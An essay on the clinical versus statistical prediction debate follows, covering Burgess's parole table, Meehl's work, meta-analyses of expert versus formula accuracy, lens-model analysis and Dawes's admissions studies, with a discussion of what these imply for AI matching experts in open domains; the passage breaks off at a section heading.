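# What the clinical versus statistical prediction debate predicts about AI surpassing experts in open domains

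## What counts as judgment, as a formula and as an open domain

The clinical versus statistical prediction debate is a long-running argument, mostly within psychology, about how to predict an outcome from the facts of a case. A parole board, a doctor or an admissions tutor can weigh the facts in their heads or apply a fixed rule to them. Researchers have compared the two methods since the 1920s, and the rule has usually done as well as the expert or better. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) counted only 8 studies out of 136 that favoured the expert. Whether that record carries over to AI in less clearly defined work, such as law or psychotherapy, depends a good deal on what one means by judgment, by a formula and by "surpassing" an expert.

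### Burgess's parole table

In 1926, prisoners in Illinois killed a deputy warden during an escape, and police searching the office found letters showing that officials had been selling paroles. The governor appointed a commission to examine the parole system. One of its members, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, contributed a way of scoring prisoners (Stevenson and Cox, 2026, *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*). He published it in 1928, using the records of 3,000 parolees from three prisons and 21 factors, including type of offence, work record, age and criminal record.

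The scoring took no more than addition. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, explains that a man got one point for each factor on which his category had a lower violation rate than parolees as a whole, and otherwise nothing. If men with steady work records broke parole less often than average, then a steady work record earned a point. Burgess added up the points and counted how many men in each band of scores had broken parole. His table for 1,000 of the men looks like this:

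| Favourable factors | Men | Broke parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

One of the 68 men at the top of the table violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 at the bottom. Three of those 19 violations were minor, but *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the men as committing further crimes.

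The *criterion* is the recorded outcome against which researchers score predictions, in this example a violation of parole. The *hit rate* is the share of predictions that turn out right. *Mechanical prediction* means combining the facts by a fixed procedure, such as a formula, table or program, that always gives the same answer for the same inputs. *Clinical judgment* means combining the facts informally, in the expert's head. The word "clinical" comes from the debate's origins in psychology, but the term covers loan officers and judges as well as doctors.

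Burgess could compare his scores with clinical judgment because two prison psychiatrists had also made predictions (Grove and Meehl's later account has three). When the psychiatrists predicted that a man would keep his parole, one was right 85% of the time and the other 80%. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. How the formula compares depends on where one draws the line between a predicted success and a predicted failure. Recht draws it at ten points, which gives hit rates of 86% for success and 51% for failure, at least as good as either psychiatrist on both. The psychologist Paul Meehl, in the 1954 book that made the debate famous, gave 76% and 69%. Those are the figures one gets from a line at seven points, and on them the psychiatrists were a little better at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. (The passage is among the extracts in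 *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.)

Neither cutoff gives a fair comparison, because the psychiatrists could call a man "doubtful" and make no prediction. Nobody knows how often they did so. If the formula also makes no prediction for the 287 men with seven to nine points, its predictions of success are correct 86% of the time and its predictions of failure 69% of the time. Both figures are higher than either psychiatrist's. This doesn't prove that the formula was better, since the psychiatrists may have called fewer than 287 men doubtful.

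The formula also improved only modestly on a simple guess. Of the 1,000 men, 715 kept their parole, so predicting success for all of them would have been right 715 times, compared with 757 for the line at seven points. Burgess also tested his points on the same men whose records had determined them, which makes any rule look more accurate than it is. Grove and Meehl think this hardly matters in so large a sample, but they also describe the points as resting on expert opinion about each factor, and Schuessler gives a different account of their origin. The passage of time was a bigger problem. Men paroled in 1939 and 1940 broke parole about 13% less often, on average, than an updated Illinois table from 1938 had projected.

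In 1934 Ferris Laune, who worked in the Illinois parole office, asked inmates for their hunches about 150 fellow prisoners. By 1950 researchers could check the hunches about 110 of them against what had happened. Schuessler reports that although the inmates knew these prisoners well, their hunches were not quite as good as Burgess's method, and neither did much better than predicting from the overall rate.

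### Kinds of data and ways of combining them

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book that grew out of lectures he gave in 1947, Meehl distinguished the kind of data used in a prediction, such as a test score, a life history or an impression from an interview, from the way someone combines the data. People on both sides of the debate had confused the two. They vary independently, since a psychologist can mull over a test score and a clerk can enter an interviewer's impression into a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) write in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that "clinical" and "statistical" refer to ways of combining data, not to where the data came from.

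Burgess's list included a man's "social type" (such as ne'er-do-well, gangster or hobo) and a personality type taken from a psychiatric examination. Somebody had to look at a prisoner and decide that he was a ne'er-do-well, so only the adding up was mechanical.

Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy had 30 items, some as interpretive as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Going by the figures that Grove and Meehl reprint, the scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45%. The staff met afterwards to decide how well each patient had done, which if anything probably helped their own score. The psychiatrists evidently noticed useful things about their patients but were much worse than the scale at combining them into a prediction.

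Meehl limited his question to problems with a small set of possible outcomes and a fixed collection of facts. He asked whether clinical judgment or a statistical rule predicts the outcome more accurately. He required that both sides have the same facts, and that nobody credit a formula with success that came from tuning it to the cases used to test it. The second requirement matters most for a mechanical rule whose weights someone has estimated from past cases with known outcomes, called a *fitted formula* here. Researchers have mostly met that requirement, but they have often broken the one about equal facts, usually by giving the clinicians more.

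Meehl's conclusion was also narrower than his reputation suggests. He found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria are, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. But nearly all of the studies predicted success in training or school, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis, and he declined to generalise beyond these. Recht notes that Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

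The best-known objection at the time came from the psychologist Gordon Allport. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of reoffending, because he is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, for reasons of his own. Meehl granted that every case is unique, but replied that a clinician who says "this one is different" is still making a prediction, and one can count how often such predictions come true. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a retrospective on Meehl's work, says nobody has since significantly improved on this defence of applying group rates to individuals.

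Once everyone agrees to count, though, much of the argument is over. Recht shows this with a short piece of decision theory. Take all the cases that look identical on the recorded facts, and let q be the share of them in which the event happens. A forecaster who has only those facts must give them all the same probability, p. One common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), where lower is better. For this group it comes to

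q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the forecaster. The rest is zero when p equals q, so the best forecast is the group's own rate, which is 34% for Burgess's men with ten points. If the scoring is by hits and misses, the best policy is to predict the more common outcome in each group, which is why drawing the line at seven points classifies more men correctly than drawing it at ten. Recht calls the contest rigged for this reason. An expert can still win by knowing something outside the recorded facts, or because the formula's estimate of q is poor or out of date. But thinking harder about the same coded facts cannot beat a rule that already has the right rates.

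### Open domains

The argument requires a fixed list of possible outcomes, facts coded in advance for sorting cases into groups, and a record of what happened that is independent of the experts. Parole has all three. An *open domain* is work that lacks at least one of them.

A barrister drafting an appeal could write indefinitely many arguments, and there is no table of how often each has won. A triage nurse in an emergency department assigns each patient one of a few levels of urgency, and the hospital later records who was admitted and who died. But she relies partly on information that nobody has coded in advance, such as how a patient walks in or a relative's tone of voice. A judge passing sentence under guidelines may have coded facts about the offence and a set range of sentences, but no later event shows whether the sentence was just, and only other judges can tell him he got it wrong.

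Many jobs have more than one of these gaps, and the gaps can move. What counts as machine-readable has grown a great deal since 1954. A language model, meaning an AI system trained on large amounts of text that reads and writes free text, can work from a patient's notes directly, with no clerk to turn them into points. That narrows the gap in inputs. It does nothing by itself to supply a missing outcome. (Nor is a language model automatically a case of mechanical prediction in the sense above. Many run with some randomness in the choice of words, and then the same notes can produce different answers on different runs.)

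Institutions can also make an open domain look closed by picking something countable and treating it as the answer. Recht regards this as a habit of modern bureaucracies and thinks it has a drawback, because a doctor or trial judge often considers benefits to the person in front of them that averages don't capture.

### Three meanings of "surpass"

The claim that AI will surpass experts can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

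The mildest claim is that AI matches the average expert. Researchers can test it by giving the same cases to an AI system and a group of ordinary practitioners, then comparing how often each is right. Most of the older research on formulas made this kind of comparison.

Showing that AI beats the best experts is much harder. Meehl complained that only five of the studies he reviewed scored clinicians individually. In a study by Melton, fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college students, and so did a formula with two inputs, high school rank and an aptitude test. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than the formula, and three were more accurate by margins small enough to be luck. Someone would have had to test those three on new sets of students to find out whether they were really better, and Meehl thought that even proof that they were would leave a serious practical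 problem.

The claim that AI replaces experts is as much about employers, laws and clients as about accuracy. Illinois began using Burgess's method in its prisons in 1933 to aid the parole board, which still made the decisions. According to Stevenson and Cox, no other state used such a tool until the 1960s. Schuessler, writing in the middle of that period, blamed political, legal, economic and ideological circumstances for the slow spread. He also did not think the tables had greatly reduced the uncertainty about individual men.

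There are three main reasons to expect experts to stay ahead of AI in open domains. Experts may notice rare, decisive facts that a formula does not use, like the broken leg that keeps a regular filmgoer at home in Meehl's example. The records may measure the outcome badly, so a system trained on them learns to predict the wrong thing. The feedback that experts and machines get on how earlier judgments turned out may also differ in amount, speed or quality.

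## What 136 comparisons of experts and formulas found

The result of a single comparison like Burgess's can depend on where someone draws the cutoff, or on which psychiatrists happened to work at the prison. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies, is less sensitive to such accidents. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, carried out the best-known one on this question. They pooled 136 studies and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. The formula was clearly ahead in 63 studies and the expert in 8, and in the other 65 they were about level. (Grove and Meehl's early count, from 1996, had one more win for the formula and one fewer draw.)

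How much weight those numbers can bear depends on which studies got in and on what "clearly" means.

### Which studies counted, and what counted as a win

According to Grove and Meehl, to be included a study had to be in English, date from the 1920s or later, concern health or human behaviour, and report the accuracy of at least one human prediction and one mechanical one. Both predictions had to be about the same people. The team excluded some comparisons in which only the experts could decline to predict, as Burgess's psychiatrists could. When "maybe" clearly meant middling confidence, they kept the study and scored the answer that way.

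In every study, the experts had at least as much information as the formula, and in most they had more. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, for instance, college counsellors and an equation each predicted the grades of new students. The equation used only an aptitude test and the high school record. The counsellors had the same information, plus an interviewer's notes, further tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and their own interview with the student. They did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men.

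The 136 studies contained 617 separate comparisons. Some studies reported a great many, so the team took the median difference within each study as its result. They put all the results on one scale and counted a difference of 0.1 or more as a clear win, a threshold that Grove and Meehl admit is somewhat arbitrary. If the expert is right 50% of the time, the formula has to be right about 60% of the time to win. The same gain in accuracy counts for more near the top of the scale, so against an expert who is right 90% of the time, about 95% is enough. For most of the range, the threshold is closer to nine or ten percentage points, and the figure of about five that Recht gives is only true near the upper end.

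Depending on the analysis, Grove and colleagues found a substantial lead for the formula in 33% to 47% of studies and for the expert in 6% to 16%. The formula's 63 wins, or 46% of the 136 studies, are also near the top of its range. Even with the figures least favourable to the formula, 33% and 16%, it wins about twice as often as the expert.

Nearly half of the studies, 65 of 136, ended in a draw on accuracy. Grove and Meehl would give these draws to the formula because it is usually cheaper, though that doesn't make it more accurate. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

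### Experience, interviews and extra information

A main aim of the meta-analysis was to find areas where experts do better than formulas, but it found none. The eight studies that favoured the expert came from different fields and involved different types of expert, and Grove and Meehl could find nothing obvious that they had in common. If experts and formulas were equally good, the 71 clear results should have split about evenly, but 63 favoured the formula and 8 favoured the expert.

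The judges ranged from complete novices to people with many years in the job, but experience made little or no difference to how well they did against the formula. The length of their professional training did not matter either. This is evidence against the idea that the formula did better because researchers recruited mediocre experts.

Interviews seem to have put the experts further behind the formulas. On the same scale, the formula's lead was 0.224 when the experts had interview material and 0.070 when they did not, or about 22 and 7 percentage points at hit rates near 50%. These figures come from different studies, so the interviews may not be the cause, although experiments on hiring suggest that people give too much weight to what they learn in interviews.

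Across all 136 studies, giving the experts more facts than the formula made no overall difference, even though the experts had more facts in seven of the eight studies they won. Both findings can be true because the experts had more facts in most of the studies. If they had more in 60% of them, for example, a random set of eight studies would include at least seven of that kind about one time in ten. Grove and Meehl guess that the eight wins came from a mixture of luck and the extra facts. That seems reasonable, but eight studies are too few to tell.

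Experts may well notice things that the formula leaves out, but in these studies the extra information did not reliably lead to better predictions.

### Holt's objections

The psychologist Robert Holt, the most persistent critic of Meehl's conclusion, argued from 1958 onwards that the comparisons were unfair to clinicians. Researchers often asked clinicians to predict outcomes outside their normal work, such as college grades, and gave them little chance to learn what success depended on. The formula had the benefit of earlier research on that question. Holt called clinicians' predictions under these conditions "naive". In his "sophisticated" version, researchers first study what the job demands, choose and test their measures accordingly, and then have a clinician weigh all the evidence. In work on selecting trainee psychiatrists, he reported that judges predicted better with the sophisticated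 method.

The meta-analysis addresses part of this objection. If experts lost because the tasks were unfamiliar, experienced judges should have matched the formulas, and they did not. Grove and colleagues also found that the formulas' advantage held regardless of the judgment task, the type of judge and the kind of data. The studies included medical diagnosis, a familiar task for doctors.

Most of what Holt's remedy adds to the clinician's method is better data, but a formula can use that too, as Wittman's scale did with psychiatrists' impressions. To show that the clinician should also do the final weighing, one would have to give a formula the same improved data and compare the results.

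Still, Holt was right that the setting matters. A pooled result can hide a type of work in which experts do as well as formulas, especially if few of the pooled studies tested experts doing that work.

### Doctors diagnosing their own patients

The best evidence for such an exception comes from medicine. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, looked for studies in which doctors and a statistical rule had diagnosed the same real patients. The rule had to have been tested on different patients from the ones used to build it. They found 31 such studies, covering 13 conditions, including blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis.

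The review scored each method on how many patients it cleared of the disease and what share of those patients had the disease after all. A good method clears many patients and misses few cases. The rule did not do better on both measures in any of the 46 comparisons. In 36 of them, the share of cleared patients who had the disease was similar for both methods.

In 41 of the comparisons, the doctors did not see the rule's answer. By the review's counts, the rule was better on one measure and no worse on the other in 7 of these. The doctors had the advantage in 14, including 1 where they were better on both measures. Another 16 were level, and in the remaining 4 each side was better on one measure. These results are very different from the 63 to 8 in favor of formulas across the 136 comparisons.

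Some of the differences come from where each side draws the line. In a study of 607 emergency patients who might have had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), the researchers applied a points system called the Wells score at two cutoffs:

| Method | Patients cleared | Cleared patients who had a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' judgment | 73% | 6.3% |
| Wells score below 2 | 54% | 4.0% |
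| Wells score of 4 or less | 74% | 5.5% |

At the lower cutoff, the rule looks more cautious than the doctors, and at the higher one it is almost indistinguishable from them. Which cutoff is better depends on how bad it is to miss a clot compared with scanning somebody who doesn't have one. The Wells score also depends partly on the doctor's judgment, since it adds three points if the doctor thinks a clot is the most likely explanation.

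Sanders and colleagues are cautious about their findings. They judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects, and the biases do not all run in the same direction. Researchers who calculated a rule's score afterwards may have known who was ill, which would bias the results in favour of the rule. But the studies of ankle injuries were probably biased in favour of the doctors. In one of them, doctors said that 62% of 647 adults did not need an X-ray, whereas a set of criteria called the Ottawa ankle rules cleared only 24%, and the doctors missed no more fractures than the rules did. These doctors probably knew that everybody would get an X-ray whatever they said. In a French randomised trial, where doctors' decisions determined who got an X-ray, they X-rayed 99.6% of patients without the rules and 79% with them.

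In 33 of the 46 comparisons, doctors also filled in a structured form about the patient before giving their opinion, which may have made them more accurate than usual. This is close to what Holt had asked for, which was experts doing their ordinary work with a patient in front of them and good data collected systematically. Under those conditions, the doctors did about as well as the rules, but the review does not test whether a rule with access to everything the doctors saw would have done better.

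*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, a second large meta-analysis, published in 2006 by the psychologist Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, is closer to Grove's result. It concentrated on statistical methods and left out other mechanical rules. According to Recht, 52% of its 48 predictions favoured the statistical method, 38% were about level and 10% favoured the clinician, which works out at 25, 18 and 5 predictions. Sanders and colleagues note that such reviews often combine fields as different as education, criminology and health care, which may be why their own review, which covered only diagnosis, had a different result.

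### Scoring by averages

Recht's argument about group rates would explain the formula's success more simply. If predictions are scored by averages, statistical rules win "almost by definition".

Suppose that 100 people have exactly the same record and that 30 of them go on to reoffend. A formula that gives every one of them a probability of 0.3 has a Brier score of

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21.

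No other single number does better. Suppose a parole officer sorts the same 100 people into 50 good risks and 50 bad risks, and gives the good risks a probability of 0.1 and the bad risks 0.5. If his sorting has nothing to do with who reoffends, 30% of each group will reoffend, and the noise he has added will make his score 0.25, which is worse than the formula's.

But suppose he is right, and 5 of the good risks and 25 of the bad ones reoffend. Then his score is 0.17 and he beats the formula. Recht's proof does not rule this out, because it covers only predictions made from the same inputs. The officer has seen something that is not in the record, perhaps that some of the men have a job waiting for them. If somebody adds that fact to the record, a new formula can use it and will also score 0.17.

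The officer can also score worse than the formula when the difference he sees between his two groups is real. If the true rates in the groups are 0.3 − d and 0.3 + d, his score is 0.25 − 0.4d. He matches the formula's score of 0.21 when d is 0.1, which means true rates of 20% and 40%. If the true rates are 25% and 35%, he does worse, scoring 0.23, because he has exaggerated the difference. An expert therefore needs to notice an extra fact and also know how much it matters. This may partly explain why the experts in Grove's collection gained so little from their additional information.

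Recht's argument works well when the expert and the formula have the same information. It explains the 136 studies less well, because in most of them the experts had more. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that an equation with two inputs will do at least as well as a counsellor with an interview, a stack of tests and an eight-page form, so researchers had to test this.

An expert may also beat the formula because the formula's rates are out of date, as they soon were in Illinois. Recht points out that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades even though they lose accuracy within a few years.

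### Meehl's limits and the base rate for AI

The formula did at least as well as the expert in 128 of the 136 studies, or 94%. Forecasters often start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. The 94% makes sense as a starting probability that AI will match experts in a new profession only if that profession resembles the cases in the studies.

Meehl's writings suggest he thought experts were needed for open-ended questions at the time, but not that they always would be. One might conclude from Recht that he held the stronger view, and if he did, then by his own account the record is no guide to open domains. In his 1954 book, he credited clinicians with a special ability to notice the unusual and pick out a pattern, but he said that statistical techniques lacked it "at present". In a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he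 answered that psychologists would mostly have to use their heads, because nobody had a formula for most of their questions. Where a formula did exist, he thought they should overrule it in cases as clear as a broken leg, but otherwise very seldom.

By 1986 Meehl was saying that no other controversy in social science had produced such consistent research. According to Recht, he also remarked that computers could still barely recognise printed characters, but he left open the possibility that they would get better at recognising patterns. Ten years later Grove and Meehl considered a very open-ended task, that of a psychotherapist deciding from moment to moment whether to speak and what to say. They thought it would be foolish to dismiss the idea of a computer that analysed the patient's words and signalled to the therapist, but they called it science fiction and said it was not the kind of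 prediction they were writing about.

So Meehl limited his claim, as Recht says, but mostly because no machine could yet do the rest, and language models have changed that. He offered neither an argument that experts would always be better at the rest nor evidence that they would do worse than machines.

For AI that predicts a recorded outcome from a fixed set of facts, 94% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that it at least matches the average expert. The estimate for being clearly ahead is only 46%, and the review of diagnosis suggests lowering it when the expert can examine the person. Neither figure is much evidence about the best experts. Grove and Meehl scoff at clinicians who assume they are the rare exception, but their objection is that these clinicians have not tracked their own accuracy, which doesn't show that there are no exceptions.

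The 94% figure is much less useful for open domains. The meta-analysis could include a study only if somebody had already built a mechanical rule and recorded an outcome to test it against, so the 136 studies sample only questions that people had managed to turn into closed ones. Drafting an appeal or conducting a therapy session could not have counted as a win for the expert, because there was no rule to compare the expert with. A language model also differs from most of the formulas in these studies because it need not have been fitted to the outcome in question.

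The findings about people probably apply to open domains better than the findings about formulas do. Even on questions with checkable answers, experienced judges did no better than novices against the formula, and extra information did not reliably help. It would be surprising if judgment were generally more reliable where nobody can check the answer, although these studies cannot rule that out.

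## Why simple formulas beat experts in psychiatric diagnosis and graduate admissions

The 136 comparisons show that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, but they do not explain why. Two lines of research at the University of Oregon partly explain it. Goldberg (1970) analyzed psychologists' diagnoses of psychiatric patients in *Man versus Model of Man*, and Dawes (1979) examined graduate school admissions in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Both concluded that experts usually know which facts matter but are bad at combining them, partly because they don't combine them the same way every time.

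### Psychosis or neurosis

Meehl had set up the diagnostic problem in the 1950s. Psychologists had to distinguish psychotic patients, who have lost touch with reality, from neurotic patients, an older term for people with milder troubles such as anxiety. They had only each patient's profile of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire. The problem should have suited clinicians, because users of the test believed that psychotic and neurotic profiles differed in their overall pattern, which adding up single scores would miss.

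Meehl collected the profiles of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics. He had 29 clinical psychologists rate every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. In 1965 Goldberg compared their ratings with various formulas, including a very simple one:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt.

To apply the rule, the user adds a patient's scores for implausibly virtuous answers, paranoia and schizophrenia, then subtracts the scores for hysteria and obsessive worry. Dawes and colleagues report that the rule was right 70% of the time. Calling every patient neurotic would have been right 53% of the time.

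Goldberg reports the psychologists' accuracy as correlations with the patients' actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The average psychologist scored 0.28 and the best scored 0.39, compared with 0.44 for the formula. Even the best possible weighting of all 11 scores reached only 0.46.

The "actual diagnosis" was the opinion of hospital staff. Goldberg marks only three of the seven samples as uncontaminated, which presumably means the staff had not seen the test results. The formula's lead was much wider than overall in two of those three samples (0.45 to 0.16 and 0.46 to 0.15) and narrower in the third (0.27 to 0.20), so contamination doesn't seem to explain why the formula did better.

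The rule did not become popular despite its accuracy. Dawes had seen it in use at only one place, a Veterans Administration hospital in Ann Arbor. The hospital dropped it because it made obvious errors, which were inevitable for a rule that was wrong 30% of the time.

### Copying the judge

Fitting a formula to outcomes requires a record of them. Goldberg gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who only occasionally learns what happened to the people who phoned. Goldberg proposes fitting a formula to the psychologist's judgments instead.

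The method uses a batch of the expert's own ratings and the coded facts of each case. Linear regression then finds the weighted sum of those facts that best reproduces the ratings. The result is a model of the expert, made without any data on how the cases turned out. Researchers call this "bootstrapping", which is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name.

Goldberg built a model of each of the 29 psychologists, and 25 of the models diagnosed patients more accurately than the psychologists they copied, though Dawes puts the number at 26. The gains were small, with the average correlation rising from 0.28 to 0.31 and the largest improvement being 0.07, but no psychologist beat his or her own model by a sizeable margin. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

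Goldberg argues that a model can predict better than the psychologist it copies because people are inconsistent. They get bored, tired or distracted, and rate the same profile differently the second time. The model always gives the same profile the same rating, but it loses anything useful the psychologist was doing that a weighted sum can't express. It predicts better only if the gain from consistency is larger than that loss.

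### The lens model equation

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist, pictured a person as seeing the world through a lens made of imperfect clues, or cues. The scores on the MMPI are cues. In 1964 other psychologists turned his picture into an equation. It requires two weighted sums of the same cues, one fitted to the outcomes and one fitted to the judge's predictions. The judge's accuracy, *r*ₐ, is then

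*r*ₐ = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

- *r*ₐ is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum fitted to them. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from these cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the weighted sum fitted to them. It measures how consistently the judge follows a weighted sum.
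- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the right weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge knows something that a weighted sum of these cues misses.

The equation follows from how regression works. Regression splits each prediction and each outcome into a weighted sum of the cues and a leftover that is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the same cues. A judge can therefore be accurate only if the two weighted sums are correlated or the two leftovers are. If predictions and outcomes both have a standard deviation of 1, the weighted sums have standard deviations of Rs and Re, and the leftovers' standard deviations are the two square roots in the equation. Multiplying each pair of standard deviations by the matching correlation, G for the weighted sums and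 C for the leftovers, gives the two terms.

Replacing the judge with the model removes both the leftover and Rs from the equation. Rs drops out because rescaling all the predictions by the same factor doesn't change their correlation with anything. The model's accuracy is therefore G·Re.

If G is 0.9, Re is 0.6 and Rs is 0.7, the linear part of the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378, and the model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. To match the model, the judge needs another 0.162 from the residual term, which is C × √(1 − 0.6²) × √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.571C. C would therefore have to be about 0.28.

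Replacing Goldberg's psychologists with models of their own judgments would have improved accuracy less. On average, their G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Inconsistency lowered the typical psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07, and seeing things in the profiles that a weighted sum misses raised it by about 0.05, so the model was slightly more accurate.

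The equation also explains why Goldberg gained no accuracy by modelling the average of all 29 psychologists. Their averaged ratings scored 0.35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model, but a model of the average scored only 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency, raising Rs to 0.89, and had also raised C to 0.13. Modelling the average therefore removed less noise and lost more insight than modelling a single psychologist.

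### How large is C?

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered results from 259 sets of judgments in 78 papers. The average C was 0.05 and the median was zero. These figures may be slightly low because the analysis treated C as zero when it was not reported, which was the case in many laboratory papers. The average in field studies was 0.09. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, cite an average of 0.08 and consider it small enough to ignore.

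All of these are far below 0.28. Experts had a higher average C, 0.17, in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection. A C of 0.17 would raise the judge in the worked example from 0.378 to about 0.475, still below the model's 0.54.

But real experts were also more consistent than the judge in the example, with an average Rs of 0.83. Combined with their average G and Re, this puts the break-even point nearer to 0.23. Models of experts outperformed the experts by only 0.01 on average, compared with 0.11 for novices. Dawes and colleagues wrote in 1993 that the part of people's judgments not captured by such models is consistently unrelated to accuracy, which seems too strong a claim for experts.

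A positive C can reflect either a subtle pattern that the expert spotted in the cues or facts that the researchers never coded. C averaged 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves and only 0.03 when researchers gave them the values. Karelaia and Hogarth take the difference as a sign that the judges were using information missing from the models.

### Where copying helps

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 52 tasks from 35 studies, excluding studies in which the judges received feedback. The models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07.

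| Group of tasks | Tasks | Average gain from using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 | 0.00 |
| Business | 10 | 0.02 |
| Education | 6 | 0.11 |
| Psychology | 9 | 0.14 |
| Other fields | 13 | 0.13 |
| Expert judges | 32 | 0.03 |
| Novice judges | 20 | 0.12 |
| Objective criterion | 33 | 0.08 |
| Test score as criterion | 15 | 0.07 |
| Somebody's judgment as criterion | 4 | 0.03 |

The differences between fields are less solid than they look. Psychology comes top because of one study of eight students, with gains as high as 0.73 on one of its tasks. Expert psychologists gained only 0.03. (Leaving out the eight students would lower the overall average to about 0.06.)

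The difference between experts and novices is also uncertain. Kaufmann and Wittmann repeated the analysis on 44 of the tasks after correcting for measurement error and similar problems. The average gain rose to 0.23, and it was now larger for experts (0.22) than for novices (0.17). The corrected figures estimate the gain under perfect measurement, so replacing a real judge with a model would probably produce a gain closer to 0.07. Only one study had tested novices and experts on the same tasks, four kinds of weather forecast, and it found no gain from using models. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that either the field or the judge's expertise affects the gain.

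They concluded that copying works best when the criterion is objective. This surprised them, because people are supposed to get better feedback on objective outcomes and so should need less help. But only four tasks used somebody's judgment as the criterion, and the confidence interval for those runs from −0.19 to 0.25, so they provide very little evidence about work that only other experts can assess.

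Even with an objective criterion, whether experts or models predict better can depend on a technical choice. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. According to Dawes, the officers were right 74% of the time and models built to imitate them were right 72% of the time. This was the only published failure of the method that he knew of. Goldberg then noticed that some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled those ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of the new models beat the officers they imitated. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, predicted correctly 80% of the time.

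### Admissions at Oregon

In the spring of 1969, psychology professors at Oregon rated 111 graduate students their department had admitted between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from 5 (outstanding) to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). In a 1971 study, Dawes compared these ratings with the admissions committee's opinion of the same students when they applied and found a correlation of 0.19.

He also fitted a formula to three facts about each student: undergraduate grades, the score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE, a standard admissions test) and how selective the student's college had been. The formula scored 0.38 on students whose records he had not used to fit it. Giving the three facts equal weight did better still, at 0.48.

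The committee's correlation of 0.19 is weak evidence. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students, and with so few people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. He also had no ratings for the applicants the committee had rejected. A study at the University of Illinois is more convincing. In that study, 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten facts about each. All 80 predicted less accurately than the models of their own judgments, and none did better than a formula that weighted the facts equally.

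The Oregon department did use a formula. Dawes and colleagues report that it could have screened out 55% of the applicants the committee had considered and rejected, without losing anyone the committee had accepted. The following year, Dawes told the other members that they would see only applicants who had passed the screening, but he secretly included some who had failed it and seemed to have a particular strength. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have any chance of admission. This was a good test of whether the formula could save the committee work, but not of whether the committee was choosing the right people.

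A dean dismissed correlations of 0.4 for a formula and 0.2 for a committee, saying that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variance is better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone supposed that the other 84% was predictable. Applicants are about 20 years old, and their careers will depend partly on whom they happen to work with and whether they fall in love. Some of the formula's error is *irreducible error*, which would remain even for the best possible predictor because the outcome is partly chance.

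### Equal weights and random weights

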